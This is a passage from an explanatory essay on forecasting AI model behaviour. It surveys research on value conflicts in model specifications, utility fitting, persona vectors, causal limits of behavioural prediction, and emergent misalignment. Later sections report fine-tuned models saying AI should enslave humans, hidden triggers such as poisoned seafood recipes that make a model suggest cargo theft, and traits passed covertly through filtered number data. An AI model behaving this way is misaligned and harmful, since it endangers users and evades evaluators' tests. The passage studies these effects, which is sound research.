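Zhang and colleagues searched for such conflicts, starting from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests in which the two values in a pair favour different replies. They also produced versions in which the user leans strongly towards one value. After they removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained. In one, a user who is about to address a company board wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

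Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies for both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each actual reply got the score of the description it matched best. If $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement among a group of models $M$ is

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\right)$$

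where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted a disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Six replies that score 5 and six that score 2 would just reach that threshold. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. Three language models judged the replies, and a reply failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 requests.

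| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the last row as a sign of faults in the specification, because if five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. They conclude that looking for disagreement between models is a good way to find such faults. The last row supports this, since its rate is 4.6 times as high in the last column as for random requests.

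Contradictions explain only a small part of the disagreement. In the last column, 17.9% of the requests drew different replies that all complied with the text, so the text leaves the choice between them open. For example, when one user asked how to build self-defence tools, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested legal alternatives. In another 77%, the judges thought the text favoured some replies over others, and only some models followed it. Better wording alone might not have made the forecast correct in most of these cases.

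The judges' disagreement complicates this interpretation. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of replies and o3 flagged 35.5%. They agreed on 67.5% of replies, compared with the roughly 51% expected if they had flagged replies independently at those rates. Much of their disagreement arose because they interpreted the text differently. Whether a reply complies is therefore partly a vague question, and anyone forecasting compliance has to specify whose interpretation counts.

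A specification can also leave unclear how a model should reply even when the models all reply the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusal follows the Spec's accuracy requirement but violates its instruction to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. A reader could not have confidently predicted the refusal from the Spec alone, but could have predicted the other models' replies well after seeing one model refuse.

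The study also found that the character of models differed between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. These are averages over requests chosen because the models disagreed strongly, so they probably exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use.

### Do models have stable values?

A specification describes what a developer intends, but researchers can also try to infer a model's values from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they preferred. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

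They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Because a model's choices vary, they gave each outcome $x$ a bell curve of utilities with mean $m_x$ and variance $s_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses $x$ about 84% of the time.

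Larger models fitted this description better. They rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, some of them disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

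Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that such results depend heavily on the form of the question. They gave five models survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. They set the temperature to zero, so random sampling cannot explain the shifts.

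They also repeated the comparison of lives in different countries, using GPT-4o. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked some countries above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of the 11 countries.

The two results are compatible, since a person with a very slight leaning might also choose "no preference" when possible and follow the leaning when forced to choose. The neutral answers call into question the size of the preference. A shocking exchange rate can come from a weak preference if the number of lives also has little effect on the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates by fitting $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta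 b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. Suppose $a$ is 0.1, so that the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, and $\Delta b$ is 0.23. The exchange rate is then ten to one, but if the standard deviation in the formula for choices is 1, the model would favour one country over the other only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

For some pairs of countries, the descriptions "GPT-4o, forced to choose between lives in two countries" and "GPT-4o, allowed to express no preference" may each nearly determine the model's answer. The description "GPT-4o's values" does not, because it omits the form of the question. Khan and colleagues accept that preferences may be stable in narrower settings and do not claim that their results invalidate all such evaluations.

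### Later tests

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found an even stronger effect of wording. The study gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that pits an individual's interest against a group's. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. An evaluator who used both versions equally often would report about 37%, which is far from the rate in either version.

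*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models judged a person's preferences instead of expressing their own. The researchers compared the difference between two items' estimated prices with the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The two figures should match, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' judgements.

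Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether fitted utilities predict anything besides choices. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models in four domains, including countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which supports Mazeika and colleagues on this point.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promise made no detectable difference.

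The models could produce better work when the prompt urged them to make an effort, and those entries won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without that urging. Promising to fund something generally harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5% against entries written with no sponsor. The models' own rankings of outcomes, however, did not affect the quality of their entries.

The rankings may still be meaningful, just as a professional translator may prefer some clients but do equally good work for all of them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities therefore seem to predict a model's choices between outcomes, including some choices outside the original format, but not how well the model will work towards an outcome it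 ranks highly.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's internal activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to do this with a persona vector, starting from nothing more than a written description of a trait. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and record the internal activity $h$ (a long list of numbers) in both cases. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

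$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{trait}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no trait}]$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activity has moved in the direction of $v$.

Persona vectors help predict the side effects of training. Training a finished model further on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, models trained to write insecure code have become malicious in unrelated conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one AI mind from another, reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Movement along these vectors predicted how narrow training would change a model's personality. On this account, training on insecure code shifts the model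 in the "evil" direction because that shift is easier to learn than a separate habit of writing bad code.

These are forecasts about a model's general tendencies, like forecasts of an average benchmark score. A developer can use them to predict that a trained model will flatter users more often, but not which users it will flatter.

A persona vector also depends on what the researchers mean by the trait word, because their description determines which examples they compare. A vector for honesty built from outright lies might not detect a misleading omission, like the one in the science curriculum. The trait can also change while the word stays the same. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the vectors through the first and longest stage of training and found that they kept changing, mostly early on. These changes corresponded to different versions of the trait,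 with sadism becoming a larger part of "evil" as that vector first developed. Two copies of a model from different points in training could therefore both score high on "evil" but misbehave in different ways.

### The game of twenty questions

All these methods assume that a model has a trait before anyone measures it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to explain why this assumption can fail. In the game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks some questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

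In a guessing game, a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time the answer was replayed. The chatbot has only the text of the conversation, which might give "cat" a 60% chance and "dog" 40%. If so, there is no further fact about which one the chatbot had in mind. The full details of the case still determine which object it will name, but they include the random seed and every later question from the user.

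*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), a paper on teaching students about AI, compares this to a "surprise version" of the game that physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In that version, no object exists at the start, and the questions and answers gradually create one.

Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to character. In their view, a chatbot starts a conversation with many possible characters that fit the text so far, and each exchange rules some of them out. The paper is mainly about models before developers train them to act as assistants. That training makes some characters much more likely than others, so a current model's caution is probably far more settled than its choice of object in a game. But the effects of framing and question format suggest that the context still partly determines how cautious the model is.

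### Hidden choices and reasoning text

Generating a message again doesn't fully test whether a model chose an object in advance, because at temperature zero it would name the same object each time, apart from rounding differences, even if it had chosen nothing. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the model's choice after every turn. They told it to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten named things. After each question and answer, they asked what it had chosen in a separate copy of the conversation, then continued the original without that exchange.

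The table gives the share of turns on which the model's choice changed. The temperature was zero, except for some reasoning models that did not support that setting.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Named things | Named things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

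The object changed at least once in nearly every game. Because sampling was off in most of these tests, the changes came mainly from the conversation itself. Each new question and answer altered the text, which led to a different object. The models are all fairly old, but the reason for the changes is not specific to them.

Reasoning before each answer did not reliably help. It can fix a choice only if the reasoning text stays in the model's context for the next turn. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily write down an object in a monologue hidden from the user, but *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat services discard the reasoning between turns. A model may choose "lighthouse" in its reasoning and answer the first question accordingly, but have no record of the word when it answers the second.

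Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that such a model cannot leave more than one secret possible and still answer consistently with each. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, "cat" and "dog", and the user guesses the letter C. The correct answer is yes for "cat" and no for "dog". But the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot be right in both.

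The argument allows some fixed secrets. A model that always picked "cat" would answer consistently, and a user who didn't know its habit would still have to guess. But a model without private memory cannot choose freely among several words and then keep to its choice. This limit disappears once something private persists between turns. In the researchers' tests, ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, while giving models a private memory restored consistency. Keeping all the reasoning text would also work in principle, but it makes the context grow very quickly.

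The problem matters outside games. In one test, the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. If the illness changes during the interview, the student may learn the wrong lesson from answers that each sound plausible. Predicting how such a session will end requires knowing both what the model is like and whether the software keeps its notes.

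### Is there a fact about the trait?

Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about whether minds have definite traits and beliefs. Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 replies are cautious. Recording each reply as cautious or not takes 1,000 bits. A code that uses the 90% rate needs only about 470, so by Dennett's standard caution is a real pattern in these replies.

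Another observer might describe the same model as deferential to experts, with different exceptions, and save just as many bits. Dennett holds that there need not be a further fact about which observer is right. Each can choose a pattern and accept its errors. His view suits forecasting because it ties the value of a trait word to the accuracy of the predictions it supports. It also allows a trait to be real in one setting and absent in another, which fits the evidence on models' values well.

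In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine made the more radical claim that two translations of a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers would ever be disposed to say, yet contradict each other, with no fact to make one of them correct. Donald Davidson extended the argument to beliefs, since an interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. When a model makes a false statement, one interpreter can call it an honest mistake and another can call it a lie. Davidson's principle of charity tells interpreters to prefer readings on which the speaker is mostly right and consistent. He compared choosing between readings that remain equally good to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

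GPT-4o's answers about human lives can be read in two such ways. A charitable reading is that the model values all lives equally and breaks ties arbitrarily when forced to choose, and a less charitable one is that it is biased and has learned to deny it. If the readings imply different behaviour, for example in how the model would divide aid between countries, more tests can help decide between them. If they imply the same behaviour in every case, no forecast depends on which one is true. Quine's kind of indeterminacy may therefore mean that the question of whether a model is honest has no answer, but it cannot make the model's behaviour harder to predict.

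A realist would reply that the trait exists and researchers have measured it badly. People's survey answers also change with the wording, and psychologists usually combine many imperfect measurements rather than conclude that people have no attitudes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It combines ten established economic tests with five new ones and describes a model's choices with a single set of preferences, which it separates from errors in decision-making. Realists can also cite Mazeika and colleagues, who predicted the utilities of outcomes from a model's internal activity. In larger models, this worked almost as well as fitting the utilities directly. But they trained the predictor on the same forced choices, so it may have learned how the model behaves in that format.

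If the realist is right, different measurements of a trait should agree more closely as methods improve. So far they agree well within one format but often poorly between formats, as one would expect if the settled facts are mostly about a model in a particular kind of situation. The realist's reply fails for the secret object in a chat without private memory, because no better measurement could find a choice that the model never made.

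## What past behaviour settles about new situations

A record of past behaviour is often the best description of a model that an outsider can get. It is most useful when new cases resemble old ones, which is why deployment simulation can give good forecasts. But companies give models new tools, new kinds of users and extra training. Even a long and accurate record from before such a change may fit several forecasts of what the model will do afterwards. This is an example of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several models that would behave differently elsewhere.

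In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an idealised agent's past behaviour settles about what it will do in new situations. They assumed a competent, consistent agent and an observer with unlimited data about it.

### An agent that acts on a world model

The agent acts as if it had a world model, an account of what causes what in its environment. It takes the action with the highest expected utility under this model, where expected utility is the action's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The world model only has to match the agent's behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside the agent.

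They describe world models with structural causal models. Such a model has a rule for calculating each variable from other variables and hidden factors, and it gives the probabilities of the hidden factors. To work out what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, written $do(z)$, one replaces its rule with a fixed value and recalculates everything else. Setting a variable is different from observing it. For example, a low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one.

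An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities there, whichever action it takes:

$$\hat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every action } d$$

Here $V$ stands for all the recorded variables, $P_d$ for their real probabilities under action $d$, and $\hat{P}_d$ for the probabilities in the agent's world model. A grounded agent's forecasts for the old environment must be right, but the agent can still be wrong about why things happen.

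The observer knows these probabilities and the utilities, but not the world model. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action because that action would not be the best choice under any world model that fits the record. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action except one.

### Two world models with the same record

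In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often each treatment works at each level. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

The table shows two world models the AI might have. Both contain five equally common types of patient, and the type is a factor that the record does not show.

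| Patient type | Natural level | What works at the natural level | Level fixed at 1, model 1 | Level fixed at 1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |

Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions for every patient and imply the same record, in which A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. When the second drug fixes the level at 1, model 1 gives success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, so the AI would choose B. Model 2 gives 80% for A and 40% for B, so the AI would choose A.

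The world models differ only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose natural level is 0. The old data cannot show how these patients respond at level 1, because none of them was ever at level 1. More data of the same kind would not help. But the AI has only one world model, which determines its choice, so the uncertainty about what it will choose lies entirely with the observer.

### The exact condition

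Theorem 1 states when a record is enough to rule something out. If someone imposes the condition $z$ and the agent sees the information $c$ about the case, the observer can rule out an action $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{s_d\,u_d}{s_d+m_d} \;>\; \frac{s_{d^*}\,u_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{s_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}$$

In the record for each action, $s$ is the share of cases with both $c$ and $z$, $u$ is the average utility in those cases, and $m$ is the share of cases without $z$. The left side is the lowest expected utility that action $d$ could have, given the record, and the right side is the highest that $d^*$ could have. The observer calculates these bounds by assuming that, in all the relevant cases the record doesn't cover, $d$ would have failed and $d^*$ would have succeeded. If the lowest value for $d$ is still above the highest for $d^*$, no world model that fits the record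 can make $d^*$ the best choice. If no action passes this test against $d^*$, some world model that fits the record does make $d^*$ the best choice.

In the medical example the AI has no other information about the patient, so $c$ drops out and both denominators equal 1. B always works for the 40% of patients whose natural level is 1, so its worst case, in which it fails for everyone else, is 0.4. A works for half of those 40%, so its best case, in which it succeeds for everyone else, is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. B's worst case minus A's best case is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out A. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out B either.

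The preference gap is B's expected utility minus A's, according to the AI's world model. Before seeing any data, an observer would know only that the gap lies between −1 and 1. The record narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the gap could still be negative or positive, so the observer can't predict the choice. Model 2 gives the lower limit of −0.4.

### When the new condition was common in the old data

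The bounds are wide because 60% of the old patients were never at level 1. Suppose instead that level 1 had been the natural level of 90% of them, with the same success rates at that level, 50% for A and 100% for B. B's worst case would be 0.9 and A's best case would be 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The preference gap would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, so the AI would certainly choose B.

If a share $q$ of the old patients had level 1, the smallest possible gap is $1.5q - 1$, so the observer can rule out A once $q$ exceeds two thirds. With only two treatments, the AI is then also strongly predictable.

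The 90% refers to the old data, which matters when the patients change. Bellot and colleagues also consider moving the AI from mostly young patients, 40% of whom have level 1, to older patients, 90% of whom do. The AI has the new percentage, but nobody knows what causes the difference. The lower bound on the gap is now −0.55, and the bound in the other direction is −1, so this method cannot exclude either treatment. Older patients at level 1 may differ in type from younger patients at level 1, so the old success rates may not apply to them. These bounds are not the tightest possible, so the AI might be more predictable than they suggest. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, no record can rule out any action.

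An observer can narrow the bounds by adding records from other environments, especially ones where somebody has fixed some of the relevant variables. Knowing the causes also helps. If the AI knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the success of treatment, it could apply the success rates seen at level 1 to patients whose level the drug had fixed. It would then choose B, and an observer could predict this from the original record alone. Bellot and colleagues consider a weaker version of this assumption, which narrows the bounds but not enough to determine the choice.

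### Agents with mistaken beliefs or other goals

Real systems will not satisfy these assumptions exactly. The paper relaxes them one at a time:

- The AI may be only approximately grounded. When the researchers let its probabilities differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of 0.1 (so that no event's probability is off by more than 0.1), a random search found preference gaps as low as −0.55, compared with −0.4 before. In the version where 90% of old patients had level 1, errors of this size would still leave a gap of at least 0.15, so the prediction would survive.
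- The AI may not notice small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out an action only if another is better by more than some threshold $\lambda$. A guaranteed gap of 0.35 is enough for a threshold of 0.3 but not for one of 0.4.
- The AI may have learned a different goal from the one the observer measures. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers by the official measure, the AI also counts this as a success at least 90% of the time. The lower bounds become −0.64 for B over A and −0.82 for A over B.

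The last relaxation is the most damaging, because the bound for B over A becomes $0.9 \times P_B(\text{level 1, recovery}) - 1$, which cannot be above zero whatever the record contains. The assumption covers only recoveries, so the AI might also count all of A's failures as successes. To rule anything out, an observer would also need some reason to think the AI and the official measure agree about failures.

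Bellot and colleagues list further limits. Their causal models have no feedback loops, and their calculations ignore the error from small samples. Their analysis also leaves out anything the AI says about its own plans and does not cover systems trained never to take certain actions regardless of utility.

A language model probably does not maximise any fixed utility, since its stated preferences depend so much on the format of the question. This weakens the positive results, because an irrational system may take an action that an observer has ruled out as irrational. The negative results are more robust, because if two perfectly rational agents can share a record and then act differently, dropping the assumption of rationality only adds more agents that fit the same record.

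### What an AI believes about fairness and harm

In this framework, a belief is any probability that follows from the agent's world model. Beliefs about what would have happened to a particular person under other circumstances are especially hard to infer.

By one definition, a decision is fair to someone if its utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. If a hiring system's offers to applicants from one group have an average utility of 0.7, the difference that a change of group would make, according to the system's world model, could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Bellot and colleagues prove that such a range always has a width of 1 and includes zero. No record of behaviour can therefore show that the system's decisions are unfair in this sense according to its world model, or that they are nearly fair. A record can still show that two groups get different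 results.

Harm is slightly easier to infer from behaviour than fairness. By the paper's definition, a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off under another decision. Bellot and colleagues say in their introduction that nobody can infer harm or fairness from behaviour alone, but their later result is milder, because success rates limit what the AI can believe about harm. If treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, a grounded AI might believe that B harms nobody compared with A, or that A would have cured all of the 40% whom B fails. It could not believe that B harms more than 40% of patients.

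### Models trained alike

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described models that came from the same training procedure and did equally well on the usual test, but performed differently on stress tests, which present conditions that the usual test lacks. The training procedure and the test score did not determine which of these models a developer would get.

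Later studies of language models are more reassuring about average scores. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of small models with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Results on standard tasks were largely stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models in many set-ups, with three seeds for each, and tested their grammar. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.02 and a mean of 0.061. For scores well above chance, these gaps equal about 1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. In a tenth of the comparisons, the gap was at least 0.16, or about 8 points.

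Two of the *PolyPythias* runs with 410 million weights were clear exceptions, with final output distributions much further from those of the other runs, according to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025). But both runs had sudden jumps in loss during training and stood out in performance, so an ordinary test could have identified them. Underspecification is a problem mainly for models that ordinary tests cannot tell apart.

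In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) directly compared the output distributions of models trained with different seeds. The models at first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never did. Agreement was also better for frequent words and function words (such as "the" and "of") than for rare words and content words. This resembles the medical example, where the record is most informative about conditions that were common in it. All the models whose sizes these studies give are far smaller than frontier models, and none of the results described here concerns unusual requests in which a model might do serious harm.

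### Training on insecure code

Extra training can also make a record of past behaviour out of date, as with the models that became malicious after learning to write insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this case in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

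The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled the answers at temperature 1, had GPT-4o rate how harmful each one was, and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Some said AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning never gave such answers to these questions. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

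Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure versions of the same code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly malicious. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intention in the training examples mattered, as well as the code itself.

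The rate of misalignment also depended on the form of the question. Asking for answers as Python code raised it in every model trained on insecure code, including some that showed no misalignment on the plain questions. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same layout as the training examples.

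Some readers think the headline rates are misleading. A commenter on the forum post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that the large figures depend on hand-picked questions or on formats close to the training data, and pointed out that replications with an open Qwen model found rates of only about 4% to 6%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, where misalignment on the paper's own benchmark rose by 13.4 percentage points and deception by 23.1. But the effect was uncommon in open models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. The evidence for the effect in GPT-4o is strong, but the 20% rate describes that model on eight particular questions, so it cannot serve as an estimate for ordinary use.

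### Had anyone foreseen it?

Before publishing, the team described the experiment to researchers who had not seen the results and asked them to predict the outcome. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, a co-author of the study, said the respondents to this "little survey" did not expect the result. He also knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* likewise describes the result as highly unexpected to the surveyed experts.

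Once the result was public, some people said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who thought that training a model to undermine users in one area would naturally make it do so in others. It argues that most such people were misremembering what they had believed. The survey supports this, because it recorded opinions before anyone knew the answer. Some researchers may have expected training to generalise in strange ways, but that expectation fits almost any surprising result. It would not have led an evaluator to test a coding model with unrelated questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner.

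The survey respondents were predicting what a training procedure would produce, which is different from predicting what an existing model will do. Once the fine-tuned model existed, anyone with access to it could have discovered its behaviour by asking it a few questions.

### Explanations that help with prediction

The most common explanation concerns the character the model plays. Evans says a model could learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same. However, an assistant who is malicious only in Python and kind everywhere else would be a very odd character, unlike those in the text the model first learned from. A generally malicious character also fits the examples and is more familiar. He stresses that this is not a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits.

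If the explanation is right, training on other kinds of bad behaviour should have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations led to misalignment rates of up to 40%. The explanation also suggests that training on harmless material could change a model's character. Evans's team found by accident that training a model to use outdated names for birds could make it write and reason as if it lived in the 19th century, although this worked only in some models.

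Researchers have also found signs of the change inside models. Wang and colleagues, as summarised by Betley and colleagues, identified a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then appears when the model responds to unrelated questions. This agrees with the evidence from persona vectors.

The most useful evidence for forecasting comes from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before fine-tuning, and found that this activity could predict detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning. It was therefore partly possible to foresee from the original model which questions would get bad answers. They also found that fine-tuning changed the internal activity for training prompts and test questions in overlapping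 ways, which helps explain how misalignment spreads from one to the other.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports another possible predictor, which is how well aligned a model was at the start. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60, which would account for about a third of the variation between models. Some of this correlation may be an artefact, because a model that scores unusually well at first, partly by luck, will tend to score lower the next time even if the model hasn't changed.

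Even with these clues, much of a model's behaviour can't be predicted from a description of its training. According to Evans, models fine-tuned the same way on the same data vary in how misaligned they are, and a single fine-tuned model can answer the same question well one time and badly another.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Developers can try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing the bad examples with good ones. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing may only hide the problem. After researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on various mixtures, it seemed aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportion of insecure code. When they added a system prompt about coding, it gave misaligned answers to the same questions, and did so more often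 as the proportion rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern under the coding prompt. This may partly explain why some studies found so little misalignment in open models.

The triggers can be quite unexpected. Evans describes a model trained mostly on normal recipes, but the recipes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model gave sensible suggestions such as freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships.

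An evaluator who never mentioned the sea could not have told this model from a harmless one, just as the medical record cannot separate the two world models. Testing a wider range of topics would help, and so would knowing that the training data contained poisonous recipes. Evans thinks sufficiently varied tests might at least reveal slightly worse behaviour, which researchers could then investigate.

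Inspecting the training data is not always enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. In related experiments, Evans says, a trait passed between models much more strongly when both came from the same original model. Someone who inspects only the numbers may therefore see nothing wrong with them, even though knowing which model produced them and which model will train on them would give a reason to expect trouble.

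In the fish example, the trained weights and the exact prompt determined the probabilities of the model's answers about the sea, apart from rounding, before anyone asked. But no record of its answers on other topics contained that information.

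## What can be computed from the weights

A model's weights contain facts that a record of its behaviour can omit. The weights and the exact input together determine the output distribution, apart from small numerical differences between servers. But a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 16-gigabyte file of numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how the model will answer. Someone who has the file and the input still has to compute the prediction from them.

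### One prompt and every prompt

A predictor can run the model on one prompt but can't try every prompt, for example to find out whether any of them would make the model reveal a certain password. Even ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens number 10⁵⁰, and for prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens the number is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts per second, would get through fewer than 10³⁶ prompts in the age of the universe. If one of those prompts revealed the password, that would settle the question, but it would stay open however many failed.

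Questions about all possible prompts are hard when there are too many prompts to test and nobody has a short argument that covers them all. An easy case is software that sets the probability of one token to zero before every draw. No prompt can then produce that token, and anyone can prove this from a line of code without running the model.
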